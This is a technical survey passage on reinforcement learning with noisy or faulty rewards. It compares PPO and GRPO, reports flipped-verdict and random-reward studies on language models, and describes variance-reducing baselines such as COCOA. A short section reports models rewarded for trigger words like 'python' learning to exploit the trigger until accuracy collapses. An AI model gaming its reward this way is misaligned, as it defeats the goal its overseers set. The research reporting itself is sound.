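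LNSS is less suited to episodes with a single hand-written score at the end. Near the end of an episode, Zhong and colleagues average over the remaining steps, so the last step receives the whole score, the step before it about half, and the one before that about a third. These surrogate rewards all contain the same rating error, and averaging one noisy score with zeros shrinks the signal as much as the noise. The surrogates also add up to more than the original score, so the agent learns a somewhat different objective.

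### PPO and GRPO compared

The comparison of PPO with GRPO on the pendulum and HalfCheetah, in which long episodes favoured PPO, was part of a larger study by Wei and colleagues. They ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size (episodes per update), episode length, type of task and how much PPO relied on its critic.

Wei and colleagues set PPO's $\lambda$ from the episode length $H$, using $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\kappa H)$, where a larger $\kappa$ means less reliance on the critic. With a fixed $\lambda$, the credit for the first action of a long episode would depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. With this formula, the observed score's weight in that credit stays near $e^{-1/\kappa}$ as episodes get longer. That is 0.005% for $\kappa = 0.1$, 14% for $\kappa = 0.5$ and 51% for $\kappa = 1.5$.

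On the pendulum and HalfCheetah, PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every setting except the 5-step pendulum. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. The three exceptions were two HalfCheetah comparisons at 200 steps and one at 25 steps, with $\kappa = 1.5$.

The language-model runs followed a similar pattern. One model answered maths problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Another typed commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. The table gives the average percentage on separate benchmarks.

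| Task | Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, $\kappa = 0.1$ | PPO, $\kappa = 0.5$ | PPO, $\kappa = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
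| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so they are less certain than the maths results, which average three runs. PPO with $\kappa = 0.5$ and 128 episodes per update roughly matched GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (91 against 342). At 2,048 episodes per update, GRPO matched both versions of PPO with 18–29% less computation.

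Wei and colleagues explain the pattern with each method's noise scale $\nu$ (its variance relative to its signal) and its *alignment* $c$, the cosine similarity between its average gradient estimate and the true gradient. With $B$ episodes, the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose GRPO has alignment $c = 1$ and noise scale $\nu = 4{,}000$, while PPO has $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 1,000 episodes, the cosine similarity is 0.64 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 100,000 episodes, it is 0.90 for PPO and 0.98 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 12,000 episodes. In measurements on HalfCheetah after training had begun, every PPO setting had lower alignment than GRPO, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

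Bootstrapping doesn't account for all of PPO's advantage. In the control tasks, which were scored from 0 to 1, PPO with $\lambda = 1$ uses the critic only as a baseline, and it scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\kappa = 1.5$ at every batch size. The critic also had information that most hand-written scores can't supply. At each step of the control tasks, it received the running total of the hidden step rewards, whereas a recipient who rates a finished delivery provides no running total. In the language-model tasks, the critic received the reference answer or the grading tests. Removing the reference answer from the maths critic's input changed accuracy on held-out problems by at most 0.9 percentage points.

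Wei and colleagues varied the sampling noise in the gradient in all these runs but didn't add errors to the rewards, so the results don't directly show which method works better with faulty scores. Their formula suggests how random rating errors might affect the comparison. GRPO copies such an error to every action, while a PPO setting that relies on its critic passes most of it to the last few actions. If the errors raised the noise scale in the example above from 4,000 to 8,000 for GRPO and from 1,000 to 1,200 for PPO, GRPO would need about 28,000 episodes per update to overtake PPO instead of 12,000.

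## Whether noise lowers final performance or only slows learning

Suppose two identical delivery robots train for 10,000 episodes each, one with exact scores and the other with ratings that vary with the recipients' moods. One could argue that the second robot ends up worse because random errors add variance to the policy gradient, so it needs more episodes to make the same progress. Since training stops after 10,000 episodes, the second robot would have made less progress by then and would deliver parcels worse.

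The derivations for REINFORCE support the claim about variance, and most operators do have a budget. In the earlier examples, the variance increased the number of episodes needed by anywhere from a few per cent to a factor of 26, depending on the task. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the robot trained on noisy scores was still catching up when training stopped. If a robot trained on exact scores reaches its best performance after 3,000 episodes, and noise doubles that number to 6,000 for a second robot, the two perform equally well at 10,000.

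A choice between two options shows how large the effect can be. One has an average reward of 1.0 and the other 0.8, and the agent tries each of them $n$ times. If a single reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, the measured difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference equals two standard errors when

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 200\,\sigma^2$$

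This takes 200 trials per option if $\sigma$ is 1, and 20,000 if $\sigma$ is 10. If the noise is Gaussian and an agent tries each option 200 times before settling on the one with the higher average, it picks the worse option 2% of the time when $\sigma$ is 1 and 42% of the time when $\sigma$ is 10. Its average reward from then on is 0.995 when $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.916 when $\sigma$ is 10. So the noise lowers final performance when the agent is limited to 200 trials per option.

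The loss is limited because noise most easily hides small differences, which matter least. If the true difference is $d$ and its standard error is $s$, the expected loss is $d\,\Phi(-d/s)$, which never exceeds about $0.17s$. For 200 trials and $\sigma = 10$, this limit is 0.17. But a robot that makes 100 decisions can lose a little on each one.

### Would more training fix it?

Noise that averages to zero doesn't change REINFORCE's average update or any policy's expected score, so the best policy stays the best. On this view, noise only slows learning, and a robot trained for longer reaches the same final performance as it would without noise.

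An operator can sometimes pay for more accurate rewards instead of waiting for more episodes to average out the noise. Timor and colleagues compare expensive, accurate reward annotations with cheap, noisy ones, and show that the best choice minimizes the cost per episode times the noise variance. Suppose a recipient charges a fixed fee per rating. Ten ratings of one delivery then cost as much as one rating for each of ten deliveries, and both reduce the rating noise by the same factor. Rating ten deliveries also averages out the effects of the robot's other choices, so it is the better option unless the deliveries themselves are expensive, a cost that the analysis leaves out.

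More training doesn't help an agent that has stopped collecting the data it needs. In the two-option calculation, both options had the same number of trials, but a learning agent increasingly picks whichever option has scored well so far. For example, an agent might try each option once and then always pick the one with the higher average. When $\sigma$ is 1, the better option's first reward falls below 0.8 in 42% of cases. The agent may then settle on the worse option, whose average approaches 0.8, and never try the better one again.

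A policy-gradient method keeps trying both options, but it can take a long time to recover from a run of bad luck. If a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing the better option through a logistic function, the expected gradient is $0.2\,p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$. An agent that bad luck has pushed to $p = 0.01$ therefore learns very slowly afterward.

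The nearest experimental evidence comes from language models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) found that rewards unrelated to answer quality can make a model's outputs more confident and deterministic. Accuracy also rose in some of the experiments, so becoming more deterministic early in training doesn't always make a model's answers worse.

Averaging also fails if the learner trains on the same errors repeatedly. Fifty passes over 1,000 rated deliveries still provide only 1,000 errors to average. A large enough network can learn to reproduce every rating, including its error. This is mainly a danger with fixed records, such as a hospital's, where nobody can collect new episodes.

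### Immediate, delayed and inferred rewards

In the 2021 paper that includes their sepsis policy, Sanz Ausin and colleagues compared noisy step rewards with a noisy reward at the end of the episode. They gave agents either the task's own *immediate* rewards after each step, the sum of those rewards as a single *delayed* reward, or *inferred* step rewards, which a neural network called InferNet estimated from the delayed reward. In the noisy versions, each step reward had a Gaussian error, so the delayed reward contained the sum of the episode's errors.

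In the simplest task, the agent had to cross a 14-by-7 grid from corner to corner, with five squares worth +1 and four worth −1. Without noise, Q-learning solved it with immediate or inferred rewards, but did no better than random with delayed ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 stopped the immediate-reward agent from solving the task completely, but harmed the inferred-reward agent much less. The shortest route takes 19 steps, so the delayed score had an error of about 0.35 or more, but this could not lower the delayed-reward agent's performance, which was already no better than random without noise.

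A repeat of the test used TD(λ), which passes each reward back over many steps at once. This agent did learn from delayed rewards, though less well than from the other two versions of the reward, and noise didn't hurt it with any of the three. So in this task, whether noise did harm depended on the algorithm. Noise may have harmed Q-learning because the algorithm takes the maximum of its value estimates, which turns random errors into overestimates.

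In another version, the agents learned from a fixed set of random episodes. Without noise, agents given immediate rewards learned the best policy from 10 episodes of data, and those given inferred rewards needed about 150. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 worsened the results for both. The choice of model also mattered a lot when the data were fixed. Noise raised the typical error of InferNet's estimated step rewards from 0.13 to 0.2, but it raised the error of an older method based on Gaussian processes, a technique for fitting smooth curves to data, from 0.15 to 0.5.

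The largest test used 40 Atari video games and a deep version of Q-learning. Sanz Ausin and colleagues counted 32 games in which inferred rewards beat delayed ones without noise, and 30 with noise. Inferred rewards matched or beat immediate rewards in 8 games without noise and 23 with it, mostly because the immediate-reward agents did much worse with noise.

The noise did less damage to the agents that used the delayed score, even though that score contains every error in the episode. This may be evidence against accumulation, or those agents may have had little performance to lose. To check, the table uses the published scores for each game to give the median share of its noise-free score that each agent kept. It covers the 40 games, not necessarily the same 40, in which all the scores are positive, so that the shares are meaningful. It also separates out the 11 games in which the delayed-reward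 agent had more performance to lose, because without noise it scored at least half as much as the immediate-reward agent.

| Reward | All 40 games | 11 games with more to lose | Other 29 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 35% | 50% | 32% |
| Inferred | 71% | 85% | 67% |
| Delayed | 75% | 78% | 73% |

The gap between immediate and delayed rewards is 41 percentage points in the 29 games and 28 points in the 11, so some of the difference seems to arise because the delayed-reward agent had little score to lose. In Kung-Fu Master, for example, noise cut the immediate-reward agent's score from 2,765 to 30 and the delayed-reward agent's from 45 to 30. The two agents also ended with equal scores in Amidar, Asterix and Kangaroo, presumably because neither had learned much.

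The explanation can't account for everything. In 9 of the 40 games, the noisy immediate-reward agent fell below the noisy delayed-reward agent. Chance could produce a good part of the remaining gap, since the middle column has only 11 games and the shares for delayed rewards range from 10% to 214%.

The errors also occurred at different steps. An agent with immediate rewards learns from a faulty number at every step, while an agent with a delayed reward receives exact zeros until the last step, which has one large error. Errors can therefore accumulate in the final score and still do less harm to a one-step method than many small errors would. Even with noise, immediate rewards gave the higher score in 26 of the 40 games and tied in 5, so the results don't suggest that an operator should discard step rewards because they are noisy.

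The sepsis experiment can't show whether noise lowers final performance or only slows learning, because it had no immediate rewards and no version without noise. Sanz Ausin and colleagues checked how often each policy agreed with the doctors' actual treatment. Patients whose treatment agreed more closely with the policy trained on inferred rewards went into septic shock less often. The policy trained on delayed rewards showed no useful pattern. However, a policy that recommends mild treatment will agree with doctors mostly on patients who were never very ill, so the lower rate of shock doesn't show that following the policy would have prevented it.

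### A robot arm with a misaligned camera

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, studied reward errors that came from a sensor rather than a random-number generator. A simulated robot arm had to touch a block, and a neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 cm. Until the gripper was within 3 cm of the block, the dense reward was $1 - \tanh(10d)$, where $d$ is the estimated distance in metres. At a true distance of 5 cm, overestimating the distance by 1.4 cm lowers the reward from 0.54 to 0.44. The sparse reward was 1 for touching the block and 0 otherwise, and did not contain this error.

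Their method, Dense2Sparse, trains with the dense reward first, then switches to the sparse one. They also rotated the camera by 5° or 10° without retraining the network. The table gives approximate total rewards per episode, which they calculated from the block's true position.

| Training reward | Camera aligned | Camera off by 5° | Camera off by 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 120 | 80 | 55 |
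| Dense only | 165 | 155 | 105 |
| Dense, then sparse | 175 | 175 | 175 |

With sparse rewards alone, the success rate fell from 95% to 50% and then 33%, even though the reward remained exact. The robot also used the camera to locate the block, so the misalignment introduced errors into both its observations and its dense reward. But the agent that switched rewards had the same poor observations and still succeeded every time, so the dense reward's errors are the most likely reason that the dense-only agent finished lower.

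In a harder task, where the arm had to lift the block, the dense-only and sparse-only agents levelled off at success rates of 65% and 60%, against 99% for the agent that switched. The sparse reward in this task also gave partial credit for touching and grasping. The dense-only and sparse-only agents therefore reached lower final performance rather than just learning more slowly, although each result comes from only three training runs.

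A rotated camera shifts its estimates consistently, and this bias moves the best policy under the observed reward away from the block. That would happen even in a one-step episode, so the result can be explained without the accumulation of reward errors that Luo and colleagues blame.

### Flipping the verdicts on maths answers

The reward for a language model's answer to a maths problem is usually just right or wrong, so researchers can inject errors at a known rate. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on maths problems and flipped the reward for every answer to a random share of the questions. They set $\lambda = 1$, so PPO used the full return, and applied no penalty for drifting from the original model.

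The untrained model scored about 5% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Training with exact rewards brought it to 75.85%. With rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, it reached 72.02%, although the shrinkage factor $1 - e_+ - e_-$ was only 0.2. Flipping 50% left no information in the reward, and training failed. Results on two other benchmarks followed a similar pattern but fluctuated more, and the run with 20% flips reached a higher peak than the run with exact rewards.

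All of these scores are the highest reached during training, which can make an unstable run look better than it is. The model also had little chance to memorize the wrong verdicts, because the 150 updates that Lv and colleagues plot, at 128 examples each, cover at most about a third of their 57,000 problems.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answer. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before its reasoning became so long that it ran out of space for an answer. They conclude that the model already had the necessary ability and that training mainly brought it out. If so, the small loss from 40% flips may reflect how easily training brings out existing skill more than how well it averages out errors.

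They also trained the model on open-ended questions, with another network as the judge. The model trained with a judge that was right 85% of the time had a net win rate only 4% higher than the model trained with a 75% accurate judge, but 25% higher than the model trained with a 65% accurate one. The less accurate judges also gave scores that were closer together, so accuracy alone may not explain the drop. The accuracy a judge needs also differs between tasks. In a study summarized by Gupta and Joshi, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the model worse than before training.

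### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards unrelated to the answer. Random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. An earlier version of the abstract also gives gains of 24.1 points for rewarding incorrect answers and 13.8 for rewarding only the format. The Llama3 and OLMo2 model families often gained nothing.

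Their explanation is that GRPO treats upward and downward pushes differently. Like PPO, it *clips* its updates, meaning it stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so clipping never stops an upward push, but it stops downward pushes at 0.72. Random rewards push both ways equally often, so a common token tends to become more common. The theorem that zero-mean noise leaves the average update unchanged applies to plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping.

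Qwen2.5-Math began to write program code more often as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the coin-toss rewards happened to strengthen a habit that was useful for these problems.

Other work casts doubt on how much the model learned. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, found a meaningless prompt that raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4% over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published baselines with official or standardized evaluations, and argue that *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers underestimated the untrained models' performance. If so, part of the apparent gain only made up for a poor test setup.

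The test problems may also have been in the model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. On a benchmark without such contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

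Contamination probably doesn't fully explain why random rewards can help, because Chen and colleagues argue that they can also help outside contaminated settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points instead to the starting model and the prompt. It reports that when OLMo-2 was trained with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the rewards carried no information in either case, the instruction must have supplied something for the random updates to reinforce.

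These explanations would also help account for the different result in Lv and colleagues' experiments, where a reward with no information failed. They used a different Qwen model and PPO with a critic, so random rewards need not strengthen the same behaviors.

### Why some errors do more damage

Random flips are the mildest errors researchers have tried, and even their effect varies. *Rate or Fate*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models training as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, flips only slow learning as long as the shrinkage factor is positive, which agrees with the objection that noise only makes training take longer. But this result assumes that nothing holds the model back.

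Many developers add a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the original model. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the original odds of a correct answer by

$$e^{(1 - e_+ - e_-)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original model is right 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.25. With exact rewards, the best policy is right 93% of the time. If 30% of the verdicts are wrong in each direction, the factor is 0.4 and the best policy is right only 55% of the time. More training can't close this gap, because the flips have changed the optimum. Noise that averages to zero would leave the optimum unchanged.

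El Mansouri and colleagues, whose study Gupta and Joshi cover, used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data. Random flips lowered their models' performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Some of this loss came from training without clipping, since restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

The effect of flips also depends on whether they hit all the answers to a question or single answers. In another study from the survey, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of single answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues had expected flips of single answers to do little beyond slowing training. GRPO's arithmetic may explain why they do more. If all eight answers in a group are right, flipping the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so every answer still gets zero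 credit. Flipping only one gives that correct answer a credit of −2.65.

The table compares several kinds of error. The figures come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, except for Lv and colleagues' result. The rows use different models and tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Error in the reward | Score with exact reward | Score with faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of questions flipped, maths | 75.9 | 72.0 |
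| A rule-based checker's own false negatives | 54.5 | 51.8 |
| Random flips, factor 0.3, mostly false negatives, code | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Random flips, factor 0.3, mostly false positives, code | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| Reward for any answer that opens with "Certainly", arithmetic | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Reward for any answer that contains "python", arithmetic | 85.6 | 0.6 |

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same shrinkage factor. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found the same for agents whose rewards came from a model that compares images with instructions. Higher reward variance may be part of the reason. Suppose one answer in five is right. A checker that fails 60% of right answers and passes 10% of wrong ones has a shrinkage factor of 0.3, as does a checker that fails 10% of right answers and passes 60% of wrong ones. The second checker's rewards have a variance of 0.22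 instead of 0.13, so training needs about two-thirds more samples for the same precision.

The last two rows cover errors that the model can cause. In these tests, Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time did no lasting harm, because its advantage was too small. More training makes this kind of error worse, since the model gets better at using the trigger.

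Wrong reference answers lie somewhere in between. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes the claim that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers the performance of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) by only about 5%. Such data may include correct answers. Zhu and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, used a model's supposedly wrong answers as references and found that 16.4% of them were right. Training on such references lowered performance by 1.5 points on average when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Unlike random flips, which have no pattern, these references reward the model for repeating its own mistakes.

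Faulty rewards can also lower performance outside the trained task. Gupta and Joshi report that training Llama-3.2-3B with Cai and colleagues' faulty maths rewards, without correction, lowered its score on a test of general science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

The choice of models and tasks limits what we can conclude from these studies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the factor of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 use a Qwen model. Most also train on single answers to maths problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training study of verifier errors in long runs with many actions, where one wrong verdict would affect every turn.

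## Removing from the return what the action did not cause

When a Friday crowd delays the delivery robot, the low score reduces the credit of all 100 actions, although none of them caused the crowd. If the building's records show how long the lift queues were, the algorithm can estimate how much of the low score was due to the crowd and subtract that amount before it assigns credit. It is difficult to do this without also subtracting part of the effect of the robot's own actions.

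### What a baseline may depend on

A baseline need not be a function of the state alone. Let $z$ be anything else on record by the end of the episode, such as the lengths of the lift queues. If $z$ is independent of the robot's action $a$ in any given state $s$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b(s,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[b(s,z) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

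This step is valid because $z$ and $a$ are independent. The inner sum is zero, as it is for a state baseline, so subtracting $b(s,z)$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged even if $b$ predicts the return poorly.

A baseline that depends only on the state can't remove noise that arrives later. In a given state, $b(s_t)$ is a single number, and subtracting a constant doesn't change a variance. If $\eta$ is a later, independent disturbance of variance $\sigma^2$, then

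$$\operatorname{Var}[G_t + \eta - b(s_t) \mid s_t] = \operatorname{Var}[G_t \mid s_t] + \sigma^2$$

The baseline can be lower when a robot starts its trip on a Friday. But if a crowd forms at second 40, no state baseline for the first 39 actions can reflect it, however well the critic predicts.

### Baselines that include outside events

Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, condition the baseline on the whole sequence of outside events from step $t$ onwards:

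$$b(s_t, z_{t:H}) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, z_{t:H}]$$

The robot doesn't need to foresee the crowds, because only the training algorithm uses this baseline, after the episode is over. The baseline introduces no bias provided that the robot's actions don't influence the outside events. Lift queues meet this condition if the robot is one user among hundreds, but not if it causes the queue by blocking the lift doors.

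Their first example is a program that sends incoming jobs to one of two equally fast servers. The best policy is to pick the shorter queue. If a burst of large jobs arrives just after a good decision, the queues grow and the return is poor anyway. With an ordinary state baseline, a standard policy-gradient algorithm had difficulty learning even this simple rule. Adding the job arrivals to the baseline cut the gradient's variance by a factor of about 50 and raised the test reward by 33%.

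Mao and colleagues also calculate the reduction in variance for a walker on a line. At each step, the walker moves one place forward or back, a random outside push does the same, and the reward is the sum of the two moves. Their calculation uses discounting, but the same method works for 100 undiscounted steps and a walker that still moves at random. The gradient estimate then has a variance of 2,500 with the state baseline and about 1,240 with a baseline that also accounts for the pushes. If the pushes are three times as strong, the variance with the state baseline rises to 12,600, while the variance with the other baseline stays the same. The remaining variance comes from the walker's other choices, which this baseline doesn't cover.

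Such a baseline is hard to learn because its input is a long sequence. Mao and colleagues tried a recurrent network that read the sequence, but it did not significantly improve on the ordinary baseline in the two tasks where they show results for it. They did better by running several episodes with the same outside events. In one version, they trained ten critics, one for each of ten fixed sequences. In the other, they adapted a single critic to each new sequence using half of the episodes, then used it to compute the baseline for the other half, so that no episode's result entered its own baseline.

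They tested both versions on sequences not used in training. On three simulated robots, one of them walking in gusts of wind, rewards were between 25% and three times higher than with a state baseline. In server scheduling and video streaming, rewards were 25–33% higher, which took the agents from worse than a conventional hand-tuned rule to better than it. The final policies showed these gains, so variance from outside events had lowered final performance as well as slowing learning, at least within these training budgets.

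An operator can't repeat the outside events in a real office, but can easily do so in a simulator. There, an operator who uses GRPO could get much of the benefit by replaying the same crowds in every run of a group, because the group's mean score would then already include the delay.

### Taking outside events out of the reward

The operator can instead subtract the exogenous part from the reward and train the agent on the remainder. Dietterich and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, because its value splits in the same way as the reward. With outside state $x$, remaining state $e$ and $h$ steps to go,

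$$V(e, x; h) = V_{\text{exo}}(x; h) + V_{\text{end}}(e, x; h)$$

The proof works backwards from the last step. At each step, the best policy maximizes over actions. The exogenous term is the same for every action, so it can move outside the maximum.

The proof requires the outside state to evolve independently of the robot and the number of steps to be fixed. If the robot decides when to finish, it can affect how many crowded seconds it encounters, and therefore the exogenous total.

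When splitting the reward, the operator can subtract any function of $x$, because the remainder may still depend on $x$. A poorly chosen function removes little noise, but it doesn't change which policy is best. If the reward is a single score at the end, the operator could fit past scores to the recorded length of the lift queues and subtract the fitted value. The queue length has to come from the building's records. The robot's own waiting time also depends on which lift it chose, so subtracting that would remove the penalty for choosing a bad lift.

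Removing the exogenous part doesn't always reduce the variance. Let $B_x$ be the exogenous part of the return and $B_e$ the remainder. The variance of the whole return is

$$\operatorname{Var}[B_x] + \operatorname{Var}[B_e] + 2\operatorname{Cov}[B_x, B_e]$$

so learning from $B_e$ alone has the lower variance only if

$$\operatorname{Var}[B_x] > -2\operatorname{Cov}[B_x, B_e]$$

Suppose the building is crowded on half the days, which lowers the delivery part of the score by 0.2, and the operator's rule adds 0.2 on crowded days to make up for it. The bonus depends only on the crowds, so it is exogenous. Its variance is 0.01 and its covariance with the delivery part is −0.01, so the condition fails. If other causes add a variance of 0.01, removing the bonus raises the variance of the whole score from 0.01 to 0.02, because the bonus was cancelling the effect of the crowds.

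The condition always holds if the exogenous reward averages zero in every state, as pure noise does. In other cases, a designer who knows how the system behaves can use formulas from Dietterich and colleagues to calculate the variance and covariance step by step.

The paper also proposes two algorithms for finding the exogenous variables in recorded data. The algorithms look for the largest part of the state whose next value can be predicted from its own current value, where also knowing the action or the rest of the state would not improve the prediction. In the paper's experiments, separating out these variables made learning much faster on some tasks but not on others.

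### Learning what to count as luck

Both of these methods need a record of the outside events, and the designer or an algorithm has to identify which variables are exogenous. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to extract the relevant information from the rest of the episode. Their method, CCA-PG, summarizes the episode in a vector $\Phi_t$ and uses it in the baseline:

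$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)\big)\Big]$$

The estimate is unbiased if $\Phi_t$ is independent of $a_t$ in each state. The mean square of $G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$ is then never larger than with an ordinary value baseline.

The independence is hard to achieve because most of what happens after an action depends partly on it. If $\Phi_t$ contained the final score, the baseline would equal the score and every action would get zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since the agent would treat every outcome as luck.

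To keep $\Phi_t$ from revealing the action, a second network is trained to predict the action from the state and $\Phi_t$. The network that produces $\Phi_t$ is trained both to help predict the return and to keep the second network's predictions no better than the policy's own probabilities.

Their first test is a one-step task. The agent sees a whole number $C$ between −10 and 10, answers with a number $A$ from the same range, and receives

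$$R = -(C - A)^2 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise. It also receives a feedback vector, which is the sum of one random vector for $C$, another for $A$, and a third multiplied by $\epsilon$. The noise therefore leaves a trace in the feedback, mixed with traces of the question and the answer.

As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient performed much worse, while CCA-PG was largely unaffected. But CCA-PG did worse at very low noise than at higher noise. The vector $\Phi_t$ was never perfectly independent of the action, so the method attributed part of the reward to chance even when almost no chance was involved. When Mesnard and colleagues put less weight on independence in training, performance dropped sharply. An operator with an accurate scoring rule can therefore be worse off using this method.

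A longer test used a version of the task in which an agent picks up a key, can then collect ten apples, and later opens a door with the key. In the noisy version, each apple gives a reward of either 1 or 10, the same for all apples in an episode, and the door gives 1. If both values are equally likely, an agent that collects every apple gets a total of 10 or 100 from them, and the standard deviation of that total is 45 times the reward for the door.

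A standard actor-critic needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while CCA-PG learned to open it quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task. Performance therefore need not suffer when noise is low, although Mesnard and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions of the action will bias the learning.

### Crediting actions that made the reward more likely

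Subtraction isn't the only way to keep luck out of the credit. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, weight each reward by how much the action changed the chance of getting it. Their method is counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA). For an action $a$ in state $s$ and a later outcome $u$, the weight is

$$w(s, a, u) = \frac{p^\pi(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

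The numerator is the probability that the agent took action $a$, given that outcome $u$ followed. Suppose the robot chooses between two lifts with equal probability, and 80% of its on-time deliveries follow choosing the correct lift. The weight for the correct lift is $0.8/0.5 - 1 = 0.6$, and the weight for the wrong lift is −0.6. If a jolt reading at step 70 does not depend on the lift, half of such readings follow each choice. Both weights are then zero, so an error in the reading does not affect the credit for choosing either lift.

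An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, used the later state as the outcome $u$. But a detailed state often reveals which actions the robot took on the way, for example through its battery level and exact position. The probability in the numerator is then 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others, and the estimator reduces to REINFORCE.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore use either the reward itself or a summary of what produced it as the outcome. They prove that the estimator is unbiased if the outcome fully determines the reward's distribution and the weights are exact. They also prove that, for a single action followed by a single final reward, using the reward as the outcome gives the lowest variance of any possible outcome, and that this variance is never higher than REINFORCE's.

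*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a table of desirable properties, which lists COCOA as giving no credit to actions that have no effect, but not as always giving credit to actions that have one. For example, suppose exactly one of the two lifts works each day and the robot can't tell which. Its choice of lift determines whether each delivery succeeds, but successes follow both choices equally often, so COCOA's weights are zero. Zero is correct for a policy gradient, since neither lift is better on average.

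COCOA has a gap that only shows up when rewards are noisy. It applies the weights to later rewards, but multiplies the reward received at the same step by the ordinary score vector:

$$\sum_t \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, r_t + \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \sum_{k \geq 1} w(s_t, a, u_{t+k})\, r_{t+k}\Big]$$

The first term is plain REINFORCE for immediate rewards, and it removes the need to learn a separate model of them. It also lets each noisy reward affect the credit of the action taken at that moment, even if the weights are perfect.

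Suppose 100 jolt readings are pure noise. With reward-to-go, they add $5{,}050\,C\sigma^2$ to the variance of the gradient. COCOA with perfect weights reduces this to $100\,C\sigma^2$, because each error reaches only one action instead of that action and all earlier ones. The remaining variance could be removed too, because the readings don't depend on any action.

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, remove it by weighting the immediate reward as well. Their method, reward hindsight credit assignment (R-HCA), uses

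$$\sum_t \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) \sum_{k \geq 0} \frac{p_k^\pi(a \mid s_t, r_{t+k})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}\, \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

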